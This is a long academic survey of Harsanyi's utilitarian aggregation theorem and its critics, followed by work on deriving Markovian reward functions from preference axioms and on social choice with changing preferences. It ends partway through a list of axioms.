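Utilitarians rank outcomes by total well-being. Harsanyi's theorem gives a weighted sum of vNM utilities, which come from people's preferences between lotteries. Harsanyi thought this was enough to support utilitarianism. In a passage that Greaves quotes, Amartya Sen replied that vNM utilities matter for predicting choices under uncertainty, but that nobody has to use them when discussing welfare. John Weymark later developed the objection, and his *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991) puts "weighted utilitarian" in quotation marks when describing the rules that Harsanyi derived.

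### Utility as the square root of well-being

Suppose that well-being comes in units, and that Ann's and Bob's vNM utilities are the square roots of their well-being. Society gives both utilities a weight of 1.

| Well-being of Ann and Bob | Total well-being | Utilities | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 10 | 3 and 1 | 4 |
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 2 and 2 | 4 |

This society satisfies all of Harsanyi's conditions and is indifferent between the two outcomes. A utilitarian prefers the first, which contains more well-being. So the conditions can hold while utilitarianism is false.

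Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that such a society is prioritarian, meaning that a unit of well-being counts for more the worse off its recipient is. If utility were instead the square of well-being, society would favour inequality, and the first outcome would total 82 and the second 32.

The square root also describes Ann's attitude to risk. An even chance of 9 or 1 has an expected utility of 2 for her, the same as a sure 4, although it gives her 5 units of well-being on average. Society is exactly as averse to inequality in well-being as Ann is to risk in her own. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think this link makes the theorem important even if Sen is right. Anyone who accepts its premises and treats people impartially must take the same attitude to inequality between people as to risk within one life.

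Weymark's version of the objection concerns the choice of numbers used to represent preferences. We can square all of Ann's utilities and still represent the same preferences, as long as we take square roots before computing expectations. If we square both people's utilities, social utility becomes a sum of the square roots of the new numbers. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) quotes Weymark's conclusion that the linearity of the social formula is meaningless, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of how to represent the same preferences.

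Harsanyi disagreed, writing that if vNM utilities represent people's interests in every policy decision, refusing to call them welfare is an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". But if the 9, 4 and 1 in the table have a meaning independent of anyone's attitude to risk, Sen and Harsanyi disagree about more than whether to use the word "welfare".

The weights raise a separate problem. Even if each person's vNM utility measured their well-being, the units of different people's scales would be unrelated, and the theorem would establish at most a weighted sum of well-being. Greaves accepts this part of the criticism. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi himself held that a moral judge who satisfies the axioms must act as if well-being were comparable between people, much as a rational person must act as if every hypothesis had a probability.

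### Where the units come from

The philosopher John Broome discusses a premise he calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, which says that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected well-being is at least as high. If this is true, expected well-being and expected vNM utility rank prospects the same way, so well-being and vNM utility are positive affine transformations of each other. A sure 4 could then no longer be exactly as good for Ann as an even chance of 9 or 1.

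The hypothesis is hard to believe as a claim about well-being that we can already measure, because it implies that a fair coin toss to double or lose all of one's well-being is exactly as good as keeping what one has. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention an indirect defence. Under impartiality, Harsanyi's theorem requires everyone to have the same attitude to risk in well-being, and neutrality might seem the natural one. This argument isn't strong, since everyone could equally well be risk-averse in the same way, for example by ranking gambles by the expected square root of well-being.

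Broome has suggested using the hypothesis as a definition instead. People can often tell which of two lives is better, but Broome doubts that they have a clear idea of how much better it is. Lotteries could supply one. If an even chance of a banana or a coconut is exactly as good for Ann as an apple, we can say that the difference in goodness between the coconut and the apple is as large as that between the apple and the banana.

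Greaves defends Harsanyi along similar lines, with an argument about what "well-being" meant before decision theory. Suppose a mover asks whether a cubic box twice as big as another needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but not if it means twice the volume. Everyone agrees on which boxes are bigger, but ordinary usage doesn't settle what "twice as big" means. Similarly, relativity split what Newton's followers called "mass" into two quantities, and textbook writers then had to choose which one to call "mass".

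Greaves tentatively concludes that "well-being" was indeterminate in this way. The early utilitarians' use of the word determined which lives were better than others, but not a single scale for measuring the differences between them. Harsanyi could therefore choose the vNM scale and still be talking about well-being. On this account, Sen and Weymark ask for proof that vNM utility matches a quantity that nobody has identified.

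To test this reply, suppose the numbers in the table are years of life in good health. Ann is indifferent between four sure years and an even chance of nine years or one. Sen could say that she is cautious about a good we can count. But measuring Ann's well-being in years assumes that the ninth year is worth as much as the second. If later years add less to a life, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 may measure her well-being better than the years do.

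Gustafsson and Kowalczyk find similar assumptions in most other measures. Counting the smallest noticeable steps in pleasure, for example, assumes that each step matters equally. The most general method asks people to rank changes, such as whether going from 1 to 4 is a bigger improvement than going from 4 to 9. It makes no such assumption, and the answers need not match anyone's attitude to risk. Sen was content to rely on introspection for such judgments. Greaves doubts that introspection can give a word a precise meaning it doesn't already have.

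In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) grants that one reply, by Broome and Risse, identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored. He still finds in it no compelling moral reason to treat differences in vNM utility as meaningful.

Greaves's argument protects Harsanyi from the charge of confusing two quantities, but it makes his conclusion less controversial. A prioritarian who finds the two outcomes in the table equally good can accept Harsanyi's social ranking in full. The only remaining disagreement is whether the term "well-being" should apply to 9, 4 and 1 or to 3, 2 and 1.

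### A utilitarian who also ranks lotteries

Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen without redefining well-being. They imagine a classical utilitarian who can already measure and compare well-being, and who ranks sure outcomes by total well-being. Their main assumption is that some ranking of lotteries orders sure outcomes as this utilitarian does and satisfies the vNM axioms and Pareto indifference.

The square root is incompatible with this assumption. By Harsanyi's theorem, the utilitarian's vNM utility must be $a\sqrt{w_A}+b\sqrt{w_B}$ plus a constant, where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are Ann's and Bob's well-being. A utilitarian doesn't mind whether Ann has 9 and Bob 1 or the other way round, so $3a+b=a+3b$, which makes the weights equal. With equal weights, 9 and 1 must tie with 4 and 4, but a utilitarian prefers a total of 10 to a total of 8.

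Other curves fail for a similar reason. Moving a unit of well-being from Bob to Ann never changes the total, so Ann's gain in weighted utility must equal Bob's loss whatever levels they start from. This requires every unit to add the same amount of weighted utility. If well-being varies continuously and people's levels can vary independently, each person's vNM utility must be a positive affine transformation of well-being. Any society that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions for these people then ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being. Strong Pareto makes the weights positive, but they may be unequal.

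How much this proves depends on whether a utilitarian should accept the assumption. Suppose a utilitarian ranks lotteries by expected total well-being, while Ann and Bob each have a utility equal to the square root of their own well-being. A fair coin toss decides whether both get 9 or both get 1. Ann and Bob each find this as good as a sure 4, but the utilitarian prefers the coin toss because its expected total is 10 rather than 8, which violates Pareto indifference. Fleurbaey and Mongin argue that Harsanyi could not consistently exempt utilitarians from conditions he imposed on everyone else, and they know of no other utilitarian who would ask for an exemption. This is a good defense of Harsanyi. But a utilitarian who thinks Ann and Bob are too cautious about their own good has a reason to overrule them, and the theorem provides no argument against doing so.

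Greaves objects that Fleurbaey and Mongin's extra functions are "uninterpreted mathematics" if "well-being" has no definite scale apart from lotteries. In that case, proving that the functions match vNM utilities does not settle whether the weighted sum establishes utilitarianism.

### A coin flip for one prize

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, attacked one of Harsanyi's premises. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, set out the example of a government with one indivisible good and two identical citizens, here called Ann and Bob. The government can give the good to Ann or toss a fair coin to decide who gets it. Many people think the coin is better because it gives Bob a fair chance.

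A society that satisfies independence cannot rank a coin flip between Ann and Bob above giving the good to Ann outright. It cares equally about both people, so "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it" are equally good. The coin flip replaces half of the chance of "Ann gets it" with "Bob gets it". By independence, swapping one equally good outcome for another makes no difference, so the coin flip is exactly as good as giving the good to Ann. Pareto doesn't rank the coin flip higher either, because the flip is better for Bob but worse for Ann.

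Harsanyi replied in 1975 that if artificial randomisation had moral value, highly counterintuitive policies would follow. Epstein and Segal call his arguments cogent but still think that randomisation can be valuable. They keep expected utility for individuals and strong Pareto for society, but replace social independence with two other conditions:

- Mixture symmetry, which is weaker than independence: if society is indifferent between two lotteries, it doesn't matter which of them gets probability 1/3 and which gets 2/3, and the same holds for any other split.
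- Randomisation preference, which contradicts independence: if society is indifferent between two lotteries but one person prefers the first and another prefers the second, society strictly prefers an even chance of each.

Together with continuity, these conditions hold exactly when a quadratic function of people's expected utilities represents society's ranking. The function must be strictly increasing, and if it ranks two different lists of expected utilities equally, it must rank their average higher. One such function is

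$$W=u_A+u_B+u_Au_B,$$

with utilities between 0 and 1. Giving the good to Ann yields utilities of 1 and 0, so $W=1$. The coin gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, so $W=0.5+0.5+0.25=1.25$. If the chances are 1/3 and 2/3, $W$ is about 1.22 whoever has the better chance.

The same function shows why someone might side with Harsanyi. Suppose the good is worth 1 to Ann but only 0.9 to Bob. Giving it to Ann still yields 1, while tossing a coin yields 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.225 = 1.175, so society prefers the coin even though Ann would benefit more. This holds as long as the good is worth more than 2/3 to Bob. People who care about fair chances may welcome this, but it gives up some expected benefit for the sake of the procedure.

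Another problem arises after the toss. Suppose that in the original example the coin lands heads, so Ann is due to receive the good. Giving it to her is worth 1, while tossing again is worth 1.25, so a society that evaluates only what can still happen will prefer to toss again after every toss. To keep to its plan, it has to take into account that Bob has already had his chance. Someone who wants to keep independence can include this history in the description of outcomes, so that "Ann gets it after a fair toss" and "Ann gets it outright" are different outcomes with different social utilities.

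Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, also argue that Harsanyi's weighted sum can fail to account for distribution. They apply utilitarianism to the rule that describes society's actions rather than to a function that measures its welfare.

### Pareto for sure outcomes only

Equality in the result is a separate concern from fairness in the procedure. As the concert example showed, Pareto indifference doesn't let society prefer a coin flip on the grounds that it keeps Ann and Bob equal. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several philosophers and economists who respond by keeping Pareto for sure outcomes but rejecting it for risky prospects, including Rabinowicz, Adler and Sanchirico, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve.

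The case for this restriction is that everyone may prefer a gamble that society might reject if it knew the outcome. Suppose that a safe plan gives Ann and Bob a utility of 0.45 each, and that a coin flip gives one of them 1 and the other 0. Each has an expected utility of 0.5 from the flip and prefers it. But someone who cares about equality may think that 0.45 each is better than 1 for one person and 0 for the other, whoever gets the 1. That person knows in advance that the flip will produce a worse result than the safe plan however it lands, yet Pareto for prospects requires society to choose the flip.

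If Pareto applies only to sure outcomes, social utility can be any increasing function of individual utilities. The concert scores of 0 for nobody, 1 for either person alone and 3 for both are acceptable again. But society will sometimes refuse a gamble that everyone wants to take. The restriction also does not answer Diamond's objection, because society still satisfies independence and so the coin flip is still exactly as good as giving Ann the prize.

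### Aggregation without expected utility

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, ask how much of Harsanyi's approach survives if neither people nor society need satisfy the expected-utility axioms. They start with one ranking of individual prospects that applies to everyone, so that it already compares Ann's prospects with Bob's. They then make three assumptions about society:

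- If each person faces the same prospect under two lotteries, the lotteries are equally good.
- If everyone is certain to end up equally well off, society ranks lotteries as the individual ranking does.
- Exchanging people's positions in one branch of a lottery makes no difference.

These assumptions determine the whole social ranking. Society must compare lotteries by the prospect of a person chosen at random from the population.

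The proof is short for two people. Take the outcome in which Ann has well-being 9 and Bob has 1. The third assumption makes it as good as a coin flip that decides who gets which. Each person then faces an even chance of 9 or 1, so the first assumption makes this flip as good as one that gives both people 9 or both people 1. Ann and Bob are always equally well off under the new flip, so the second assumption applies. An outcome of 9 and 1 is therefore better than one of 4 and 4 exactly when an even chance of 9 or 1 is better for one person than a sure 4. The last step may need outcomes that are impossible in practice, such as everyone living like a king, and McCarthy and colleagues accept that their theorem relies on such cases.

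If the individual ranking satisfies expected utility, society must maximise expected total utility. Harsanyi had assumed expected utility for society as well, whereas here it follows. Without expected utility for individuals, the sum can disappear. McCarthy and colleagues give the example of a cautious rule that multiplies each unit of welfare by the square of the probability of getting it. For four people, it gives these scores:

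| Welfare of the four people | Score |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 5, 0, 1, 1 | 0.8125 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| 5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.3125 |

In the second row, a randomly chosen person has a 3/4 chance of at least 1 unit and a 1/4 chance of 4 more. Squaring these chances gives 9/16 + 4 × 1/16. Changing the first two people's welfare from 1 and 1 to 5 and 0 makes things worse when the last two have 1 each, but better when they have 0. No weighted sum of individual utilities can produce this pattern, because the last two people's terms would be the same before and after the change.

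The rule looks egalitarian, but it ranks Diamond's coin flip no higher than giving Ann the prize outright. Either way, a randomly chosen person has an even chance of getting the prize. The third assumption alone implies that the two options are equally good, since it allows us to exchange Ann and Bob in half of the cases. To give value to fair chances, Diamond's supporters must therefore reject this form of impartiality as well as independence.

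### When people have no view

Completeness is easier to give up. As the previous section explained, Danan and colleagues represent an undecided person with a set of utility functions, and they allow society to be undecided too. If society must find one lottery at least as good as another whenever everyone does, then, under their technical condition, each function in society's set is a weighted sum of one function from each person's set. Society can be more decided than its members, by using only one function from each person's set, or less decided, by using several lists of weights even though every individual has complete preferences.

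This freedom lets society ignore doubts that everyone shares. Suppose Ann and Bob are both torn between two ways of valuing a clinic and a library:

| Outcome | First valuation | Second valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Library | 1 | 2 |
| Clinic | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |

Neither Ann nor Bob can say which building is better. Society can still adopt the first valuation alone and build the clinic. This satisfies the condition because whenever they both find one lottery at least as good as another, the first valuation also ranks it at least as high.

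Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, add a condition that prevents this. If nobody finds one lottery at least as good as another, society must not do so either. Neither Ann nor Bob finds the clinic at least as good as the library, or the reverse, so society must also reserve judgment. If Ann prefers the clinic and Bob is undecided, society may prefer the clinic or reserve judgment, but it may not find the library at least as good.

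Kurata and Nakamura assume that all the utility functions agree that some outcome is strictly better than another. They prove that their condition then holds exactly when, for every choice of one function from each person's set, society's set contains a weighted sum of those functions, with nonnegative weights that are not all zero. Society must therefore keep any valuation that everyone shares. If society also respects unanimous preferences in the ordinary way and everyone has the same set of functions, society must have that set too, up to changes of scale. In the example, society then cannot rank the clinic and the library, and if it can afford only one, it has to choose on some other basis.

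## When one person's preferences can be written as rewards

The numbers added up in Harsanyi's theorem each describe a whole future, but learning algorithms work with a reward for each step, which the vNM axioms do not provide. Under these axioms, Alice can assign any number to any future, so the value she gives "clean tonight, then cook every day" need not be related to the value she gives "cook every day". We have to know when one person's values come from a reward function before we can ask whether Alice's and Bob's combined values do.

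### From consistent plans to rewards

In 2019, Pitis derived rewards from dynamic consistency, which requires today's ranking of plans for tomorrow to agree with tomorrow's ranking. The derivation also needs two assumptions. The first, Markov preference, is that Alice's ranking of prospects does not depend on the date or on how the robot reached its present state. The second is that she is indifferent between two policies that produce the same random future, even if they would differ in a situation that never comes up.

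Choose a state $s$ and an action $a$, and let $T(s,a)$ be the probability distribution over next states. Each plan $\Pi$ for everything after $a$ now has two values. $V(s,a\Pi)$ is what it is worth today to take $a$ and then follow $\Pi$. $V(T(s,a),\Pi)$ is what $\Pi$ is worth once the robot has acted but before it learns the next state. By dynamic consistency, both put all plans in the same order. Both also value a coin toss between two plans at the average of the plans' values, so both are vNM utilities for the same preferences. Such utilities can differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant. Call the multiplier $\gamma(s,a)$ and the constant $R(s,a)$:

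$$V(s,a\Pi)=\gamma(s,a)\,V(T(s,a),\Pi)+R(s,a).$$

This is the generalised Bellman form. The Bellman equation for an ordinary MDP is the special case in which $\gamma(s,a)$ is the same for every state and action.

Suppose the robot cleans tonight. One plan for the days after is worth 10 tomorrow and another is worth 0, while cleaning followed by each plan is worth 13 and 4 tonight. The difference between the plans shrinks from 10 to 9, so the discount factor is 0.9, and the reward for cleaning is 4 because the second plan adds nothing to it. A third plan is worth 5 tomorrow, as good as a coin toss between the first two, and by dynamic consistency Alice must also consider them equally good tonight. Cleaning followed by the third plan is therefore worth the average of 13 and 4, which is 8.5, or 4 + 0.9 × 5. The first two plans determine the reward and the discount factor, which then give tonight's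 value for every other plan.

The reward still depends on where zero falls on Alice's scale. Adding 10 to all her values changes the reward for cleaning from 4 to 5, although her preferences stay the same. In general, adding $c$ to every value adds $c(1-\gamma(s,a))$ to the reward. A positive reward therefore does not mean that Alice likes the action. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to words, and the preferences that rewards express to the meanings of those words. On this view, two reward functions mean the same thing if they produce the same ranking.

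Markov preference fails if Alice wants the robot to water the plant only when it did not do so yesterday. Pitis restores the condition by splitting states, so that two histories ending in the same place count as the same state only if Alice ranks all future policies alike after both. Two versions of each state are enough for the plant example. But in the worst case, a finite environment needs uncountably many, and a reward function on such states is of little practical use.

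### A discount factor that varies

The derivation does not require $\gamma(s,a)$ to be the same for every state and action. Pitis gives the example of an agent that walks forever along a cliff with a high, a middle and a low path. The agent can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back.

| Start | Plan | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Stay forever | 100 |
| Middle | Stay forever | 0 |
| Middle | Jump down at once | 80 |
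| Middle | Stay one step, then jump | 70 |
| High | Stay forever | 50 |
| High | Jump down twice at once | 70 |
| High | Stay one step, then jump twice | 60 |

No constant discount factor below 1 fits these numbers. Adding a step along the high path before a future worth 70 gives a future worth 60, so the step's reward would have to be $60-70\gamma$. The reward for a step along the middle path would have to be $70-80\gamma$, which is larger by $10(1-\gamma)$. Staying on the middle path forever would then be better than staying on the high path forever, but in the table it is worse. The numbers do fit if the discount factor can differ between paths, with a reward of 25 and a discount factor of 0.5 for each step along the high path, and a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 0.875 for each step along the middle path.

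A constant discount factor is still enough to describe the best policy. For any constant $\gamma$ below 1, Pitis proves that exactly one reward function gives the correct values to the optimal policy and to every one-step departure from it. With $\gamma=0.9$ on the cliff, this reward function assigns −30 to staying high forever and −20 to staying in the middle forever, which ranks these two bad policies in the wrong order. This error matters a great deal for aggregation, though it hardly matters to an agent that serves one person and always finds the best policy. The best compromise between Alice and Bob is usually not the best policy for either of them, so the robot has to know how much each of them minds a suboptimal policy.

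The discount factor can even exceed 1. The economists Richard Meyer and Larry Epstein had derived similar formulas in which it cannot, because they assigned a utility to each individual trajectory and assumed that these utilities are bounded. If an action multiplies later value by more than 1, repeating it enough times before a trajectory with nonzero utility pushes the total utility past any bound.

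Pitis avoids this conclusion by valuing prospects rather than trajectories. Suppose an agent that tries to stay on the high path trips half the time and slides to the middle, from which it jumps down, and suppose that the discount factor for trying is 1.2. The value $X$ of always trying to stay satisfies

$$X=25+1.2\,(0.5X+0.5\times 80),$$

so $X=182.5$. An agent that never tripped would collect an unlimited total, but the probability of that is zero. Since the agent stays up only half the time, each further step on the high path counts for 0.6 of the one before.

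Pitis does require horizon continuity, which means that the far future must eventually stop mattering. If the agent follows $\Pi$ for $n$ steps and then switches to any other policy, the value must approach that of $\Pi$ as $n$ grows. The derivation of the Bellman form does not use this condition, but Pitis showed in 2026 what can go wrong without it. In a problem with a single state, a safe action has a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.5, and a risky action has a reward of −25 and a discount factor of 2. The best deterministic policy always takes the safe action and is worth 20. Suppose the agent also receives an entropy bonus for spreading its choice over both actions. If the bonus lifts the value of the state above 25, the risky action is worth more than the state itself, and the value grows without limit. With a large enough bonus, the Bellman equation has no finite solution.

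The 2026 paper also narrows Pitis's 2019 derivation, which treated an agent's random choice between plans as a lottery and so applied independence to it. If independence covers only chance that the environment imposes, the axioms establish the Bellman form only for deterministic plans, and Pitis has to assume that this form extends to states where the agent randomises. Further conditions then determine the value of such a state, mainly that the relative odds of two actions depend only on the difference between their values, and that the loss from removing an action depends only on how often the agent would choose it. With at least three actions, the value of a state must be the average value of the actions plus $H/\beta$, where $H$ is the entropy of the choice and $\beta$ measures how strongly the agent favours better actions. For three equally good actions, this extra term is $\log 3/\beta$.

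### Constant discounting and plain sums

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh start from lotteries over finite trajectories. Their first new axiom is memorylessness: if two lotteries $L$ and $M$ both begin where trajectory $\tau$ ends, then "$\tau$, then $L$" is at least as good as "$\tau$, then $M$" exactly when $L$ is at least as good as $M$. Together with the vNM axioms, this holds if and only if utility has the form

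$$u(t\cdot\tau)=r(t)+m(t)\,u(\tau),$$

where $t$ is a single transition, $m(t)$ is positive, and the empty trajectory has utility 0. They call an MDP with such a utility an affine-reward MDP. The proof uses the same uniqueness argument as Pitis's.

Under memorylessness, a step can change how much everything after it counts. Suppose the robot can take the lift to the kitchen, with a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 0.5 on later rewards, or the stairs, with a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 1. In the kitchen, it can cook, which is worth 10, or clean, which is worth 8. The lift has a higher reward than the stairs, and cooking has a higher reward than cleaning. But taking the lift and cooking is worth 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7, while taking the stairs and cleaning is worth 1 + 8 = 9.

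A stronger axiom, additivity, rules this out. It concerns two larger lotteries, each of which has a branch that begins with the same past $\tau_1$ and occurs with the same probability. Replacing $\tau_1$ by another past $\tau_2$ in both branches must not change which lottery is better, even if the remaining branches differ. This means that the past may change neither the direction of a preference about the future nor its strength. To see why every multiplier must then be 1, start from a coin that yields $\tau$ on heads and nothing on tails. It is as good as a coin that yields nothing on heads and $\tau$ on tails. Add the transition $t$ before whatever comes up on heads. By additivity the two coins are still equally good, so

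$$r(t)+m(t)\,u(\tau)=r(t)+u(\tau),$$

and $m(t)=1$ unless $u(\tau)=0$. Utility is then the plain sum of the rewards. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh bring discounting back by letting the process end at random. If it has a 10% chance of ending after each step, a reward of 0.3 per step has an expected total of 3.0, the same as with a discount factor of 0.9. But this discount belongs to the environment, so Alice and Bob would have to share it.

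Bowling and colleagues put the discount factor into the preferences with an axiom they call temporal $\gamma$-indifference. For any transition $t$ and any lotteries $A$ and $B$ over histories,

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B\;\sim\;\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A,$$

where $\sim$ means indifference and $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1. In terms of utility, this means that

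$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,[u(A)-u(B)].$$

Delaying both options by $t$ multiplies the difference between their utilities by $\gamma(t)$. If $A$ is worth 10 and $B$ is worth 4, a step with a discount factor of 0.5 reduces the difference from 6 to 3, regardless of the step's reward. Setting $B$ to the empty history gives $u(t\cdot A)=r(t)+\gamma(t)u(A)$, where $r(t)$ is the utility of $t$ alone. Bowling and colleagues prove that the vNM axioms and this fifth axiom all hold if and only if such a reward function exists, and they have formalised the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

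| Condition added to the vNM axioms | Utility of $t$ followed by $h$ |
|---|---|
| Memorylessness | $r(t)+m(t)u(h)$, with $m(t)>0$ |
| Temporal $\gamma$-indifference | $r(t)+\gamma(t)u(h)$, with $0\le\gamma(t)\le1$ |
| The same, with one $\gamma$ for all transitions | $r(t)+\gamma u(h)$ |
| Additivity, or temporal indifference with $\gamma=1$ | $r(t)+u(h)$ |

Bowling and colleagues describe memorylessness as their fifth axiom with any nonnegative discount factor allowed, but their proof works only for positive ones. If $\gamma(t)=0$, nothing after $t$ counts, so Alice is indifferent between "$t$, then $A$" and "$t$, then $B$" even when she prefers $A$ to $B$, which violates memorylessness. A zero discount factor is still useful because it can mark the end of an episode.

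The usual constant discount factor therefore assumes that Alice's later preferences shrink by the same proportion whether she is waiting for the robot to cook or to clean. Dynamic consistency does not require this, and it's hard to see why rationality would. A designer could test the assumption with two-step histories. If cleaning once is worth 0.3 and cleaning twice in a row is worth 0.57, the second cleaning adds 0.27, so the discount factor for cleaning is 0.9. Repeating the test with cooking would show whether its discount factor is the same.

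*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) later connected the fifth axiom to agents that care about the whole distribution of their returns. It proves that, given the four vNM axioms, the fifth holds exactly when the utility is "indifferent to $\gamma$", which roughly means that discounting two options by the same factor cannot reverse the preference between them.

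### Trajectories or prospects

The two approaches use nearly the same formulas to describe different preferences. Pitis considers preferences between prospects, while Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, and Bowling and colleagues, consider preferences between lotteries over finished histories.

Pitis added to the objection illustrated by the vase on the stairs in 2023, arguing that people who care about what could have happened may have preferences over trajectories that violate independence. To rate a trajectory lower for a near miss, Alice also has to guess what the robot would have done if it had dropped the vase.

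Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh consider their approach simpler than Pitis's. A prospect contains an entire policy, so the prospects form a continuous, high-dimensional space, whereas finite trajectories can be listed one by one. They also need only one axiom beyond the vNM axioms, while Pitis needs two and an assumption. Their approach is also more practical, because Alice can watch recordings of two trajectories and choose the better one. Pitis concedes that people have no obvious way to express preferences between abstract prospects.

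But preferences over finite trajectories do not determine how to rank policies that run forever. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh assume that a policy's utility converges to a limit. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some time on, its history so far is always at least as good in expectation. Abel and Ho call this definition natural but only one of several options. It can leave some pairs of policies unranked. Suppose there is no discounting, and one policy earns 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, while the other earns 0 and then the same sequence. Their running totals are 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 1, and they keep alternating, so neither policy stays at least as good as the other and the definition does not rank them. Harsanyi's theorem does not apply to preferences that leave policies unranked.

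For a single person, the choice between prospects and trajectories makes little difference to the reward function, since one can apply Pitis's formula step by step and add up the discounted rewards along any trajectory. For aggregation, prospects seem the better starting point because Pareto indifference applies to options whose outcomes nobody knows yet, and in a sequential problem each option includes what the robot will do later. However, a designer then has to infer Alice's preferences over prospects from her reactions to trajectories, and this inference depends on the assumption that she ignores near misses.

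### What Markovian rewards cannot express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of a reward. The hypothesis is trivially true if a goal is just one deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note, one can then give a reward of 1 for the policy's action in each state and −1 for any other action.

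Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, considered three richer kinds of goal: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. For each kind, they proved that some goals in some environments have no Markovian reward function. Their main example has two states and two actions, like a robot that alternates between the kitchen and the lounge and, in each room, either always sweeps or always mops. Alice accepts only the two policies that sweep one room and mop the other.

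With Markovian rewards, a policy's value is the sum of a kitchen part and a lounge part. "Sweep both" and "mop both" therefore have the same total value as the two mixed policies, just as "both go" and "nobody goes" had to match "only Ann" and "only Bob" in the concert example. So the two mixed policies cannot both be better than the other two. This is true for any transition probabilities and any discount factor. Suppose both mixed policies were better. Any change to a mixed policy's action in a single state would produce "sweep both" or "mop both", which are worse. But if a policy is not optimal, changing its action in some single state improves it or at least does no harm, so both mixed policies must be optimal. Then sweeping and mopping are each optimal in each room, and all four policies are equally good, which contradicts the assumption.

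Whether rewards can express a goal also depends on how strictly they must match it. Suppose Alice accepts any policy that sweeps at least one room. No reward function makes the three acceptable policies exactly equal and "mop both" worse, because rewards are added across rooms, so if those three are equal, "mop both" must be equal too. A reward for each room swept does rank all three above "mop both", which is enough if Alice doesn't mind "sweep both" ranking highest.

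Abel and colleagues also give an efficient test for whether suitable rewards exist. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to earn it. Every condition on values is therefore a linear condition on rewards, so linear programming can find suitable rewards or show that there are none. They applied the test to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward function, and the share of sets with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a goal can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them, so a designer who does not know where the robot will work may be unable to write its rewards.

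In another of their examples, a policy is acceptable only if it would take a certain action in a state that the robot never reaches. Bowling and colleagues do not count this as a goal, since the acceptable and unacceptable policies produce identical histories. Pitis's assumption about policies with the same random future also excludes it. The sweeping example is a more serious problem, and it violates the fifth axiom. Alice wants the robot to mop the lounge if it has swept the kitchen, but to sweep the lounge if it has mopped the kitchen.

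The problem goes away if the state records what the robot did in the first room, because an ordinary reward can then depend on whether the second action differs from the first. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* shows that reward machines, which add a small memory of this kind, can express the same ranking of the four policies. So can a nonlinear function of the total reward, such as one that peaks when the robot has swept exactly one room. An entropy bonus or a similar adjustment to Markovian rewards cannot. The example therefore shows only that the state has to include whatever Alice's preferences depend on, not that rewards cannot express her goal.

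Other work keeps the states and adds rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markovian rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies. In the sweeping example, one reward could count swept rooms and another mopped rooms, and a policy would be acceptable if it earned some of each. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for lexicographic MDPs, in which one reward takes absolute priority over the next. Absolute priority violates continuity. If Alice gives safety absolute priority over dinner, no chance of a better dinner, however large, makes up for even the slightest extra risk. Her preferences then have no vNM utility, so Harsanyi's theorem, which adds people's vNM utilities, can't be used to combine her preferences with Bob's.

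## A utilitarian reward when people's preferences change

The derivations of reward functions in the previous section assumed that Alice's preferences stay the same. But a robot that cooks for Alice and Bob every night will influence what they like to eat. In *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, Kulkarni and Neth (2020) make people's preferences part of the state of an MDP and ask which reward functions are utilitarian.

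### The Social Choice MDP

Kulkarni and Neth adapt the Social Choice MDP, a model from Parkes and Procaccia's *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences* (2013). The paper's main example is MoveOn, an online advocacy group. When MoveOn campaigns for a cause, its members' opinions change, and this should affect which cause it takes up next. A state in the model is a profile, which lists every member's ranking of the alternatives. An action is the choice of one alternative, which affects the next profile. Kulkarni and Neth replace the rankings with utility functions, so a profile $U$ assigns a number $U_i(x)$ to each person $i$ and alternative $x$.

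A reward function $R(U,x)$ then ranks the alternatives in every profile: $x$ is at least as good as $y$ in $U$ when $R(U,x)\ge R(U,y)$. This lets Kulkarni and Neth apply axioms to rewards that economists wrote for social rankings. They use four:

- Pareto: if everyone's utility is higher for $x$ than for $y$, then $x$ has the higher reward.
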